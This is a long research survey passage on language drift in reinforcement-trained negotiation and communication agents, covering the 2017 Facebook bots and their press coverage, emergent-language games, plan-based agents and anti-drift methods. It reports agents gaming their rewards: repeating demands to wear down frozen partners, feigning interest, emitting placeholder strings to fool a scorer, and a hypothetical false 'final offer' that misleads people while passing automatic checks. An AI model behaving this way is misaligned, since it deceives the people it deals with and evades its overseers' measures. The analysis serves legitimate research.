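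Facebook's researchers thought these messages meant something. In an interview with Fast Company's design site, quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, Batra suggested that if an agent writes "the" five times, its partner could take this to mean that it wants five of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translated one of Bob's lines as a request for three items, with everything else going to Alice.

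However, Batra's example was hypothetical, and Kahn's translation has no counterpart in the paper. The transcript doesn't fit a simple counting code well. Alice repeats "to me" at least seven times in every message, whether the number before it is zero or one. Each pool in the published game had at most seven items in total, so the repetitions are unlikely to be a count of balls. Kahn also called the shorthand efficient, but Alice's messages are about twenty words long, while the crowdworkers averaged 7.6 words per turn.

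A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a deal. That is weak evidence of a code, because two agents that had learned to enter the same default division would also reach deals, whatever they wrote. To show that the words carried information, the researchers would need to swap messages between games and see whether the agreed divisions changed, but they published no such test.

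Some of the repetition may simply have been a fault of the networks. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, found the transcript strikingly similar to what Google Translate then produced from nonsensical input. He was willing to call the agents' system a language in the loose sense of "machine language", but doubted that it had the word and sentence structure of a human language, though he noted that there was too little information to tell.

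The spokesperson added that in other runs, after the researchers adjusted the model, the agents kept their messages readable but developed bad negotiating strategies. Later coverage mostly ignored this detail.

### The shutdown that was not a shutdown

Early coverage was fairly calm. Snopes describes the Fast Company article of 14 July as free of dystopian alarm. The next day, Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that artificial intelligence posed an existential risk, and some later reports linked the two stories.

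By the end of July, newspapers were reporting that Facebook had shut its system down in alarm. According to Kahn, the Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". Gizmodo collected other headlines, including one claiming that Facebook's engineers had panicked and shut the system down. A British tabloid quoted a robotics professor who warned that similar technology could be lethal in military robots. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* reported that "things got out of hand" and that the agents had created their language from scratch.

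Corrections followed within days. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (1 August 2017) mocked the panic and traced it to research that Facebook had published in June. A BBC technology reporter looked into the claims, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017). In a post on his Facebook page, Batra called the coverage irresponsible and wrote, as Business Standard reported, that analysing a reward function and changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as "shutting down AI".

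Mike Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He said the team wanted agents that could talk to people. In some experiments the agents weren't using English words as people do, "so we stopped those experiments" and used other techniques. The headlines were partly true, since the researchers did end some training runs. They ended them because the runs weren't producing agents that could talk to people, and researchers routinely stop unpromising runs.

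The agents started as models trained to imitate English and drifted away from it during reward training, rather than creating a language from scratch. Batra said this happened because there was "no reward to sticking to English". Neither agent lost points for odd wording as long as the other responded well.

Some of the more careful accounts introduced new errors. The Register reported that the researchers had found and fixed a software bug, but Lewis and colleagues described no bug. They had chosen to update both agents, disliked the result, and kept one fixed instead. Pacific Standard wrote that people knew they were dealing with bots, when the researchers had told them that their partners were human. It also said the private language made the agents better negotiators, but the agents that did well in the published tests had trained against a fixed partner and spoke English. Lewis and colleagues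 published no bargaining scores for agents that had both been learning, so outsiders could not tell whether drifting from English helped them.

The story resurfaced in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to discuss setting up private channels. Batra told Kahn it felt like watching the same movie again. Kahn said the causes were probably different. The language of Facebook's agents had drifted because reward training was changing their parameters, while the models on Moltbook were no longer learning and were probably repeating patterns from science fiction and human posts. Batra added that the Moltbook models' training data must also have included coverage of his experiment. Kahn thought private codes could return if developers used much more reinforcement learning to train groups of agents together, the condition under which the codes had appeared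 in 2017.

### Agents that started without English

Other researchers at the time were deliberately having agents invent languages. Their experiments show more clearly what reward alone can do, because the agents' training included no English.

Kottur, Moura, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, trained a questioner and an answerer together on a guessing game. The answerer saw one of 64 objects, which varied in shape, colour and style, with four options for each. The questioner couldn't see the object but knew which two attributes it had to report, such as colour and shape. The agents exchanged single symbols, which had no meaning at the start, over two rounds. Both were rewarded if the questioner got the two attributes right.

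With 64 symbols available to each agent, the pair learned to play almost perfectly on the objects they had trained with. But the answerer could succeed by ignoring the question and giving every object its own code. On combinations of attributes not seen in training, the questioner got both answers right only about a quarter of the time. The agents had learned something like a list of names for the training objects, which didn't cover new ones.

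To prevent such a list, Kottur and colleagues then cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and removed its memory of the previous round, so it could only respond to the current question. The questioner had to ask about one attribute at a time, and the answerer had to reply with its value. Accuracy on new combinations of attributes rose to about three quarters. The resulting code was closer to human language in that its parts could be recombined, but the researchers had more or less forced this on the agents by restricting the channel. The researchers could not tell from a high reward which kind of code the agents had learned.

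The two agents in that game wanted the same thing. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gave conflicting interests to agents that knew no English. The agents divided a pool of items much as in Facebook's game, but both learned by reinforcement learning. The number of turns varied at random, so neither agent could count on making a final take-it-or-leave-it offer.

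The agents could communicate over two channels. One carried formal proposals stating how many of each item the sender wanted, and the game enforced any proposal that was accepted. The other carried cheap talk, which consisted of nonbinding messages made of arbitrary symbols. When only the symbol channel was open, each agent still submitted proposals to the game, but its partner couldn't see them.

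Cao and colleagues compared selfish agents, each rewarded for its own points, with prosocial agents, each rewarded for the pair's total. The selfish agents used the formal proposals to reach fairly even divisions but got no real benefit from the symbols. The prosocial agents learned to use the symbols and came close to the highest possible total.

The feigned-interest dialogue shows how much this change of reward matters. A selfish agent that demands the books and hats would earn 10 points, the same as if it took only the hats. The combined score is 12 in the first case and 16 in the second. A prosocial agent would therefore lose 4 points by keeping the books, which gives it a good reason to reveal that they are worthless to it.

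Cao and colleagues took their result to suggest that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. As a general rule this is too strong, because cheap talk can work between selfish players whose interests are close enough. Their agents may have failed to find a code that was available to them. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) later trained selfish agents that learned to communicate in a partly competitive game, and communicated more when their interests were closer.

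The selfish agents' failure also helps explain why Facebook's agent could mislead its partner. In Cao and colleagues' game, the listener was also being trained, so it could learn to ignore a selfish speaker's unreliable symbols. Facebook's agent trained against a frozen listener, which could not learn to discount the word "deal" however often the agent used it misleadingly.

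## Training the strategy and leaving the wording alone, 2017 to 2019

Facebook's 2017 agents stayed readable because the researchers froze the listener and kept retraining the speaker on human dialogues. But the speaker used the same parameters to decide what to ask for and to word the request. Suppose it writes "i need the hat" and gets a good deal. The useful decision was to hold out for the hat, but the reward also makes this exact phrase more probable. Since probabilities add up to 1, other ways of asking, such as "could i have the hat", become less likely. Over thousands of games, the agent can end up using only a handful of phrases. A garbled sentence that happens to come before a good deal also becomes more probable.

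Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) pointed out in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* that learning word by word is also slow. An agent that writes three eight-word messages makes 24 choices, each from its whole vocabulary. If it instead chose a plan for each message, credit for the final score would be divided among only three choices.

Between 2017 and 2019, three groups built agents that first choose a plan, z, and then write a message, x, to fit it:

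p(x | c) = Σ p(z | c) p(x | z, c),

where c is what the agent knows at that point and the sum runs over the possible plans. Reward training changes p(z | c), the choice of plan, and leaves p(x | z, c), the wording, as imitation left it. (CICERO, a Diplomacy program from 2022, also writes its messages to fit planned moves.) In two of the designs the network worked out its own set of plans, and in the third the researchers wrote the list.

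### Plans learned from what happens next

Yarats and Lewis sorted messages by their effect on the negotiation. Their network assigned each message in the human dialogues to one of 50 categories, with a separate set of 50 for each pool of items. Another part of the network saw only the categories, not the words. From these it had to predict the next message and the division that the players would choose if they stopped talking at that point. The loss was

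L = Σ [ − log p(xₜ₊₁ | z₀ … zₜ) + KL( p(a | z₀ … zₜ) ‖ π(a | x₀ … xₜ) ) ].

The first term is the imitation loss on the next message. The second measures how far the predicted division, a, is from the prediction of a separate model, π, that reads the full text. For each message, the training procedure tried every category, kept the one that fitted best, and adjusted the parameters to suit it.

Wording affects this loss only if it changes what happens next, so paraphrases tend to share a category. For a pool of two books, one hat and two balls, one category contained both "i would like the hat and 1 book" and a message in which the speaker refused to give up the hat but offered the other side one book and both balls. The two messages share few words but propose the same division.

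Yarats and Lewis then trained a planner, which picks a category, and a writer, which turns that category and the conversation into a message. Only the planner sees the agent's private values directly. Reward training changed only the planner.

The categories helped even before reward training. The new agent scored 6.75 points against a word-by-word imitation model, while that model scored 5.33 against a copy of itself. The categories also improved rollouts, because ten candidate messages sampled the old way may all be paraphrases of one offer. When the researchers drew each candidate from a different category, the average score against an agent without rollouts rose from 7.81 to 8.41.

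They then ran 1,415 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, in which people rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Points with people | Language rating |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word, imitation only | 5.30 | 3.56 |
| Word by word, reward training | 6.01 | 3.52 |
| Word by word, rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 |
| With plans, imitation only | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| With plans, reward training | 6.26 | 3.60 |
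| With plans, rollouts | 7.45 | 3.55 |
| Another person | 6.64 | 3.85 |

The agents with plans beat their word-by-word counterparts on both measures, but by less than expected from the tests between machines. The lead of the planning agent trained by imitation fell from 1.4 points in those tests to 0.12 with people. The ratings are weak evidence that separate training protected the language, since reward training lowered the rating of the agent with plans by 0.08 points and that of the word-by-word agent by only 0.04. The perplexity results are better evidence. When reward training changed every parameter, the agent reached high scores only by becoming much worse at predicting human dialogue, while training the planner alone raised the score and did little harm to those predictions.

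Separate training also reduced repetition. In the agent's dialogues, 1 percent contained a repeated message, compared with 12 percent for an agent trained by the 2017 method. Yarats and Lewis treated repetition as a form of extortion, in which the agent repeats a demand until the other side gives in. However, an agent with plans can choose the same category twice and word it differently each time, so the count may miss repeated demands. Yarats and Lewis didn't report how many chats with people ended without a deal.

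### Five responses or two hundred

Zhao and colleagues let the network invent a much larger set of plans. In their best agent for this game, each plan had ten symbols with 20 possible values each, which allows about ten trillion combinations. The network learned to use the symbols while imitating the Deal or No Deal dialogues. The researchers then used reward to train only the part that chose the symbols, with no further training on human text. For comparison, they trained a word-by-word agent with one supervised update for every four reward updates, as in 2017. Both agents practised against the same frozen imitation model.

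| Agent | Perplexity | Points | Deals reached | Different responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, imitation only | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Word by word, reward training | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Latent actions, imitation only | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Latent actions, reward training | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The last column counts the different responses an agent used across all the test scenarios. The word-by-word agent used just five and earned slightly more than its rival. It had learned that if it insisted on the hat and the ball several times, the frozen partner would eventually agree. In one sample dialogue it sends "I need the hat and ball" three times. The partner replies that it has to have the hat, then accepts.

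The agent with latent actions used 202 responses, and Zhao and colleagues took this as evidence that it had learned new strategies instead of exploiting the partner. Their own examples suggest that it did exploit the partner. In one, the agent asks for the hat and the balls, the partner refuses, and the agent repeats the request in different words. The partner then accepts, giving the agent all 10 points. The other example follows the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues tested these agents only against the simulated partner, so it's unclear whether people would have given in.

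Perplexity rose from 5.35 to 6.14 even though reward training didn't change the part of the network that generates text. The increase must therefore come from the agent's new choices of plan, which supports the earlier caution from Lewis and colleagues that higher perplexity may partly reflect a different strategy. The text could still be poor, because reward training may lead the agent to choose plans that the text generator wasn't trained on during imitation. Zhao and colleagues suspected this problem in a version that represented plans as continuous numbers and was often unstable under reward training.

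The difference was larger in a second task, answering customers' travel and booking requests. The word-by-word agent's perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11, and it learned to exploit the scoring program by writing strings of placeholders for train numbers and dates. The latent-action agent reached the same success rate of about 79 percent with a perplexity of 5.22.

Researchers have since separated strategy from wording in systems built on large language models. In *Dialogue Action Tokens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) froze a language model and trained a small planner to steer each of its messages, so that training for reward would not degrade the language. *FishBargain* (2025) describes an assistant for sellers on an online flea market. Its planner picks an action, such as proposing a price, and a language model writes the message.

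### Haggling over used goods

In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) defined the plans by hand. They also wanted richer conversations than the book-and-hat game produced, so they took 1,402 advertisements from the classified-ads site Craigslist and paid crowdworkers to haggle over the items. Both players saw the listing price, and the buyer also had a private target of 50, 70 or 90 percent of that price. The dataset, CraigslistBargain, has 6,682 dialogues, with about twice as many words per turn as Deal or No Deal. *Iterative Policy Optimization* uses the same kind of task to train a language model as a seller.

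The agent had three parts:

1. A parser used hand-written rules to turn each incoming message into a dialogue act, a short code for the move. "How about $50?" becomes propose(price=50).
2. A manager, which was a neural network, read the sequence of acts and chose the next one. It had fewer than ten kinds of act to choose from, plus a price.
3. A generator looked up sentences that people had written for that kind of act in a similar context, picked one, and filled in the price.

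Reward training changed only the manager. It could not make the agent's sentences ungrammatical, because people had written them.

The acts leave out much of what negotiators write. The parser treats the first price in a conversation as a proposal, so a seller who mentions having paid $300 for an item might appear to be asking $300. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by having language models submit binding offers separately from their messages.

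The acts also don't record whether a sentence is true. The researchers had encouraged workers to embellish, and one buyer in the dataset pleads for a discount because of a very sick mother. An agent that reuses human sentences can repeat claims like this without being rewarded for lying. For example, in a sample chat about a fitness tracker, the agent tells the seller "yes, i really need one". Rewarding the acts could make the agent bluff more about prices, but it can't specifically reinforce a false sentence, because the manager doesn't choose sentences.

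### Readable agents that refused to budge

To train for profit, He and colleagues gave each side a utility of 1 at its own target price and 0 at the midpoint between the two targets. The seller's target was the listing price. For a listing price l, a buyer's target b and a final price p,

u(buyer) = (m − p) / (m − b), with m = (l + b) / 2,

and the seller's utility is the same number with the opposite sign. A $275 television with a buyer's target of $192 has a midpoint of $233.50, so a sale at $225 is worth about 0.2 to the buyer and −0.2 to the seller. Both get −1 if there is no deal. The agent trained for 5,000 dialogues against a frozen imitation model.

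Crowdworkers then chatted with the agents and rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had behaved like a reasonable human.

| Agent | Human-likeness | Utility | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% |
| Words, imitation only | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% |
| Words, reward training | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Acts, imitation only | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% |
| Acts, reward training | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% |
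| Acts, with a compromise rule | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% |

Reward training at the word level reduced the agents' language to a few stock sentences. The profit-seeking agent's three most common sentences made up 81.6 percent of everything it wrote. It nearly always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. Two other word-level agents, one rewarded for fair outcomes and the other for long conversations, used only three sentences each. These agents don't seem to have had the supervised updates that Facebook mixed in, which may have made the repetition worse. But the word-level agent that Zhao and colleagues trained did have those updates, and it still ended up with five responses.

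The act-level agent still wrote readable English, but it learned to name a price and insist on it. Only 22 percent of its chats ended in a deal, a lower rate than the word-level agent's.

The training reward shows why this looked like a good policy. If the partner gives in with probability q, insisting on the target price earns

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

on average, while settling at the midpoint earns 0. Insisting is better whenever the partner gives in more than half the time. He and colleagues found that the frozen partner often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas people became annoyed. The utilities in the table appear to cover completed deals only, since an agent that failed in 78 percent of its chats could hardly average 1.00 otherwise. If failures count as −1, as they did in training, the agent's average with people was about −0.56, compared with −0.11 for the imitation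 agent it started from. Reward training had made it much worse with people by its own measure of success.

The same thing happened in Deal or No Deal, where reward training cut the act-level agent's score with people from 5.2 to 3.3 points and its agreement rate from 67 to 38 percent. Separating strategy from wording protected the English in both games but did not prevent hard bargaining, because the agents still trained with the partner that had rewarded stubbornness. Kwon and colleagues used the same kind of acts and tested their agents with 101 people. The agent trained with a partner that was also updated reached a larger share of Pareto-optimal deals than one trained against a frozen partner.

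### Splitting the difference

He and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy that used no reward training. A model of human dialogues chose the kind of dialogue act, and a hand-written rule chose the price. Whenever the agent made a counter-offer, it proposed the average of the two sides' current prices. It rejected formal offers worse than its bottom line and accepted the rest.

This agent reached a deal in 75 percent of its Craigslist chats and had the highest human-likeness rating of any program. With failures counted as −1, its average utility was about −0.08, slightly better than the imitation agent's and far better than that of either agent trained for profit. For Deal or No Deal, the researchers wrote a rule that estimated what the partner wanted and conceded the items worth least to the agent relative to their value to the partner. The agent using this rule and its human partners averaged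 5.2 points each and reached deals in 72 percent of chats.

However, an opponent who knows the rule for compromise can easily exploit it. If the seller of the television stays at $275 and the buyer starts at $192, the buyer's next offers are $233.50, $254.25 and about $264.63, so the seller gets nearly the full price without conceding anything. A formal offer of $275 would work even faster, because the buyer's bottom line in this system was the listing price and it would accept immediately. The crowdworkers evidently didn't take much advantage of this, since the agent did well against them, but He and colleagues didn't test it against an opponent that knew the rule.

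## How language drift was measured, 2019 to 2020

Language drift occurs when a trained agent's words move away from the form, meaning or use that people give them. It is hard to measure in a negotiation because nobody knows what the agent should have said. In 2017, for instance, Lewis and colleagues saw perplexity rise after reward training but couldn't tell whether the agent's language or its strategy had changed.

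In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) used a translation task instead of bargaining, with a human-written reference for each message.

### Translating through English

Two networks passed a sentence along a chain. Agent A read a French sentence and wrote an English one. Agent B read only A's English and wrote German. The sentences were captions for photographs, and the dataset had a caption in all three languages for each of its 30,000 images. The reward depended only on the German:

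R = log p_B(German caption | A's English).

A learned from this reward by REINFORCE, while B learned to predict the German caption from A's messages. Both agents changed together, as in the runs that produced Facebook's repetitive 2017 transcript. This training did not use the human English captions, so the researchers could check A's messages against them.

The researchers scored both languages with BLEU, which measures how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The agents had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of TED talks. After they trained together on the captions, the German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51 and the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

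One French caption described an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. Agent A's English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The message left out the man, but agent B's German translation included him. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reported the same problem in a simpler game, where agents reconstructed some objects correctly from incorrect messages.

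Some words also took on new meanings. In one run, A wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human English had "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the agents must have settled on this use while training together.

Training also did not reward agent A for ending a sentence, and the agent tended to repeat the same word. The researchers had to cap each message at the length of the French original, because excessive length alone would have lowered the BLEU score.

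Most of the improvement in German did not depend on drift. When the researchers froze A and trained only B, the German score reached 22.37 and the English score stayed at 27.18. Training A as well raised the German score by only about 2 points and lowered the English score by 15 points.

### Rewarding fluency, then meaning

An obvious remedy is to reward A for writing sentences that a separate model of English finds probable. Lee and colleagues tried this, and then added a reward for messages that matched the photograph. The full reward was

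R = log p_B(German | English) + β₁ log p_LM(English) + β₂ log p_G(photograph | English),

where the two β values set the strength of each addition. Neither translator saw the photographs. A separate model, trained to match pictures with captions, supplied the last term.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only B trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
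| Both trained, German reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With photographs | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With fluency (Wikipedia text) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With fluency (Wikipedia text) and photographs | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| With fluency (photo captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| With fluency (photo captions) and photographs | 26.24 | 27.86 |

The fluency reward based on Wikipedia text recovered about 9 of the 15 lost points, mainly by restoring grammar. On a set of sentences from TED talks, A now produced "to" in 55 percent of the cases where the human translation had it, up from 22 percent. The rate for nouns rose only from 38 to 39 percent, and the rate for adjectives fell from 32 to 21 percent. In the caption about the old man, A's sentence became almost grammatical but no longer mentioned that his jacket was black.

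A fluency reward can't do much better because it doesn't measure whether the message matches what A is supposed to convey. Lee and colleagues gave an extreme example, in which an agent that means "2 elephants and 1 lion" writes that democracy is a political system. If B has learned what that sentence stands for, the German reward and the fluency reward will both be high.

Adding the photographs brought back some of the content. The figure rose to 33 percent for adjectives and from 18 to 26 percent for verbs, and the researchers no longer found swaps like "punk" for "child". But English BLEU rose by only 1 to 2 points, and repeated runs of the same method often differed by about that much. Lee and colleagues found the gain statistically significant, but they tested sentences from only one run of each method, so the gain could still be due to chance variation between runs.

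The choice of text for the fluency model made a larger difference. Training it on photo captions, with no photographs, gave better English than using Wikipedia text and photographs combined. Some of the gain may be stylistic. A had learned its English from talks, so a reward for sounding like a caption would bring its sentences closer to the human captions even if it did nothing to prevent drift.

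The constrained agents also produced better German than the unconstrained agents. Lee and colleagues suggested that the constraints helped by narrowing the range of codes the agents had to search. The drifted English therefore served the agents' own purposes less well than the English they learned under the constraints.

### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues studied language drift again in 2020, using their picture game, in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it out. They distinguished three kinds of drift and proposed a way to measure each.

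Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. After reward training without constraints, one speaker described a camping scene with "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. A general model of English detects this easily because it assigns such a message a very low probability.

Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. Describing a picture, one speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" for the ground. The sentence is good English, so detecting the error requires either a model that takes both the sentence and the picture as input or a comparison with captions people wrote for the picture.

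Pragmatic drift is a gap between how the speaker's own listener interprets a message and how a person would. For example, the caption "Mike has a hat" was fluent and true, but it told only the speaker's own listener which picture to pick. Scores based on the text alone can miss this, so Lazaridou and colleagues compared how well the speaker did with its own listener and with people.

### What human listeners understood

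The pictures were cartoon scenes, each with about six human captions. Most of the speakers started from a captioning model trained to imitate these captions. Its only input was the target picture, so it had no information about which details would distinguish the target from the other picture.

The researchers used a joint listener, which learned alongside the speaker, and a fixed listener, which learned only beforehand, from human captions chosen to share few words with the other picture's captions. They also collected 400 human judgements for each speaker. The table shows results on the harder pairs of pictures for speakers that trained with a joint listener. In the last column, more negative numbers mean less probable English.

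| Speaker | Success with joint listener | Success with people | Log probability of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Reward training | 82% | 62% | −442.0 |
| Reward training with KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Reward training mixed with captioning | 94% | 71% | −18.1 |
| Reranker, direct score | 92% | 81% | −10.2 |
| Reranker, listener estimate | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

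Reward training made the speaker worse with people than the captioning model it started from, just as it had made some bargaining agents worse. The KL penalty, which grows as the speaker's word choices depart from the original model's, repaired most of the grammar, but people still understood this speaker less often than the plain captioning model. The speaker that mixed reward training with captioning scored best with its joint listener, but people understood it much less often than they understood either reranker.

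The rerankers left the captioning model frozen. For each picture, the model wrote 20 candidate captions, and reward training affected only the choice among them. The more successful reranker scored each caption s by

p(target | s, both pictures) × p(s | target picture).

The speaker scores each caption by multiplying its own estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the right picture by the probability that the captioning model gives the caption. Suppose only the target picture shows a yellow hat, and the captioning model gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.3 and "Mike has a yellow hat" 0.2. If the speaker estimates the chances of a correct choice at 0.5 and 0.9, the scores are 0.15 and 0.18, so it sends the more specific caption.

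With human listeners, this reranker came within one percentage point of the 87 percent that listeners achieved with human captions selected to fit the pair. But a reranker can only choose from the sentences the frozen model generates, and Lazaridou and colleagues warned that a more general language model might produce 20 sentences, none of which suit the situation.

Freezing the model that writes the sentences also doesn't rule out semantic drift. The caption about a tent in a tree came from the reranker with the direct score, which ignored the probability the captioning model assigned to each sentence. The captioning model probably produced a wrong description now and then, and the reranker could favour it if the listener had learned to respond well to it.

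The fixed listener was a much better guide to human understanding than the joint listeners. When the researchers retrained four of the speakers against it, three did better with people. The speaker with the KL penalty rose from 69 to 75 percent, and the direct-score reranker from 81 to 86 percent. But the reranker scored 93 percent with the fixed listener, so it had probably also learned some of that listener's quirks.

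### Human sentences with private meanings

Lazaridou and colleagues then isolated pragmatic drift by having a reranker choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and accurate. They varied how much of the two agents could change during training.

| Parts changed by reward training | Joint listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
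| Choice of caption and speaker's vision | 92% | 90% |
| Choice of caption and both agents' vision | 96% | 88% |

The more the agents could adapt to each other, the better they did together and the worse people did with the same speaker. Chance could explain much of the 4-point drop among people. The change in the gap between the joint listener and people is more convincing, since the listener went from 4 points behind to 8 points ahead. It must have been getting information from the choice of caption that the words did not give to a person.

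Testing messages on readers that weren't trained with the writer is still useful for current language models. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small models on maths problems, rewarding only the final answer. They cut each model's written reasoning short at various points and had other models guess the answer it was leading to. For two of the three, the reasoning was harder to follow than that of copies trained to imitate worked solutions. Versions of these two models from separate reward-training runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning, which suggests that each run had drifted differently. The third model could already solve many of the problems and showed almost no extra drift. All the readers were models, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would follow the reasoning.

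Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach in principle. The proof concerns the best possible model, not the one that training finds, so it is consistent with the translation game, where constraints improved the German. Their formal definition of drift is so broad that a model can count as drifting just by becoming more certain of its answers, even if its reasoning stays the same.

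### Misleading a person without misleading the copy

The players in the picture game wanted the same thing, so the speaker had no reason to deceive. Pragmatic drift could have worse effects in bargaining, where an agent might mislead people with a message that never misled its training partner. This is an inference from the picture game, since neither Lee and colleagues nor Lazaridou and colleagues tested honesty.

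Suppose two copies of a bargaining agent learn together, and both start writing "this is my final offer" early in every negotiation. Each copy learns that another offer usually follows, so it ignores the phrase and keeps bargaining. The phrase gains the speaker nothing in training, but a person may believe it and accept a bad deal. The agent would then benefit from a false statement even though training never rewarded it for deceiving anyone.

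The usual checks would not reveal a false final offer. The message is ordinary English, so its perplexity is low, and the agent's self-play copy responds sensibly, so the training scores look normal. Researchers would have to ask people what they took the message to mean and compare their answers with what the agent did next. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of research on agents that learn to communicate, found that most work with human language relied on automatic measures such as BLEU and log-likelihood, which cannot distinguish a real final offer from a false one.

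## Keeping agents close to human language, 2019 to today

Once researchers could measure language drift, they began comparing ways to prevent it. Every method keeps something fixed while the reward changes the rest, and each has a drawback, which may be a lower score, longer training or the need to collect more human data.

### Going back to the human data

In 2017, Facebook's researchers mixed supervised updates on human dialogues into their agents' reward training. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, compared several schedules for combining the two kinds of training and called these methods supervised self-play. They treated the training as a search for a language that both agrees with the examples and earns a high reward.

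They used two cooperative games in which a speaker and a listener trained together. In one, the speaker described an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and the listener had to reconstruct it. The examples came from an artificial language with a separate word for every value. In the other, the speaker described a photograph in English and the listener had to pick it out of ten. The researchers then tested how well the listener understood messages in the target language.

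The listeners did best when they learned from all the examples before any self-play. Some researchers had hoped to do the reverse, letting agents invent a language and then teaching them to translate it into a human one. A smaller game with one property and ten words shows why starting with self-play is harder. The agents saw examples for only some of the words. Those that learned from the examples first later used self-play to match the remaining words with the remaining values. Those that started with self-play already had a working code, and the examples corrected only the words they covered, so some values ended up with two words and the code no longer worked.

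In the photograph game, the agents also had to keep returning to the examples. Their performance in English usually fell after a block of self-play and recovered after the next block of supervised updates, and it improved over the whole run. Agents that switched to self-play and never went back did much worse. Freezing the speaker some of the time helped slightly, but the alternating schedules performed similarly, and Lowe and colleagues were unsure whether the schedules would rank the same way in other settings.

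A larger improvement came from training 50 agents from different random starting points and teaching one student to imitate them all. Letting the 50 agents vote worked better still, but it requires running all 50 every time.

The two conditions are compatible in these games because a clear English description is a good way to identify a photograph, and Lowe and colleagues assumed this compatibility when they set up the problem. In bargaining the conditions can conflict, because an agent trained on human dialogues also learns when to give in.

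### Learning from a copy that has drifted

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* presents a method that uses human data only at the start. The student is a speaker and listener that have already learned from human examples. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Copy the student. The copy is the teacher.
2. Train the teacher's speaker and listener together on the game's reward.
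3. Have the teacher's speaker write messages for a set of situations, and train the student's speaker to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
4. Freeze the student's speaker and train its listener to understand it.
5. Go back to step 1 with the updated student.

The imitation in step 3 is kept brief so that the student picks up the regular parts of the teacher's language, which appear in many messages, but not the odd habits it would have to memorise one by one. In most rounds, a separate model of English assigned higher probability to the student's sentences than to the teacher's.

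In the French-to-English-to-German translation game, agents trained together without any anchor gained 11.3 BLEU points in German and lost 10.2 in English. With seeded iterated learning, the German score rose by 12.6 points and the English score held steady. The table compares more methods, each at the point where its German score was highest. By then, the unanchored agents had lost nearly 15 points in English. The last column shows how often a separate model could use the English message to pick the right photograph out of 20.

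| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| English writer frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| No anchor | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7% |
| Human data, weight 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 13.6% |
| Human data, weight 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7% |
| Human data, weight 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 21.7% |

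In the middle rows, the training loss is the game's loss plus the weight shown times the imitation loss on human translations. A weight of 1 prevented nearly all the drift, and its German score was less than one point below that of seeded iterated learning. The new method therefore had only a small advantage if the designer had already found the right weight.

Agents with good scores also sometimes wrote very poor English. For a photograph of a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the agent trained with seeded iterated learning wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". When 22 people compared translations, they clearly preferred both anchored methods to training without an anchor, but there were too few comparisons to tell which of the two they preferred.

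The method has to run throughout training. When the researchers stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued ordinary joint training, the English score soon fell sharply each time, while the German score kept rising. The agents had stayed close to English only because the imitation steps kept removing the changes that the reward introduced.

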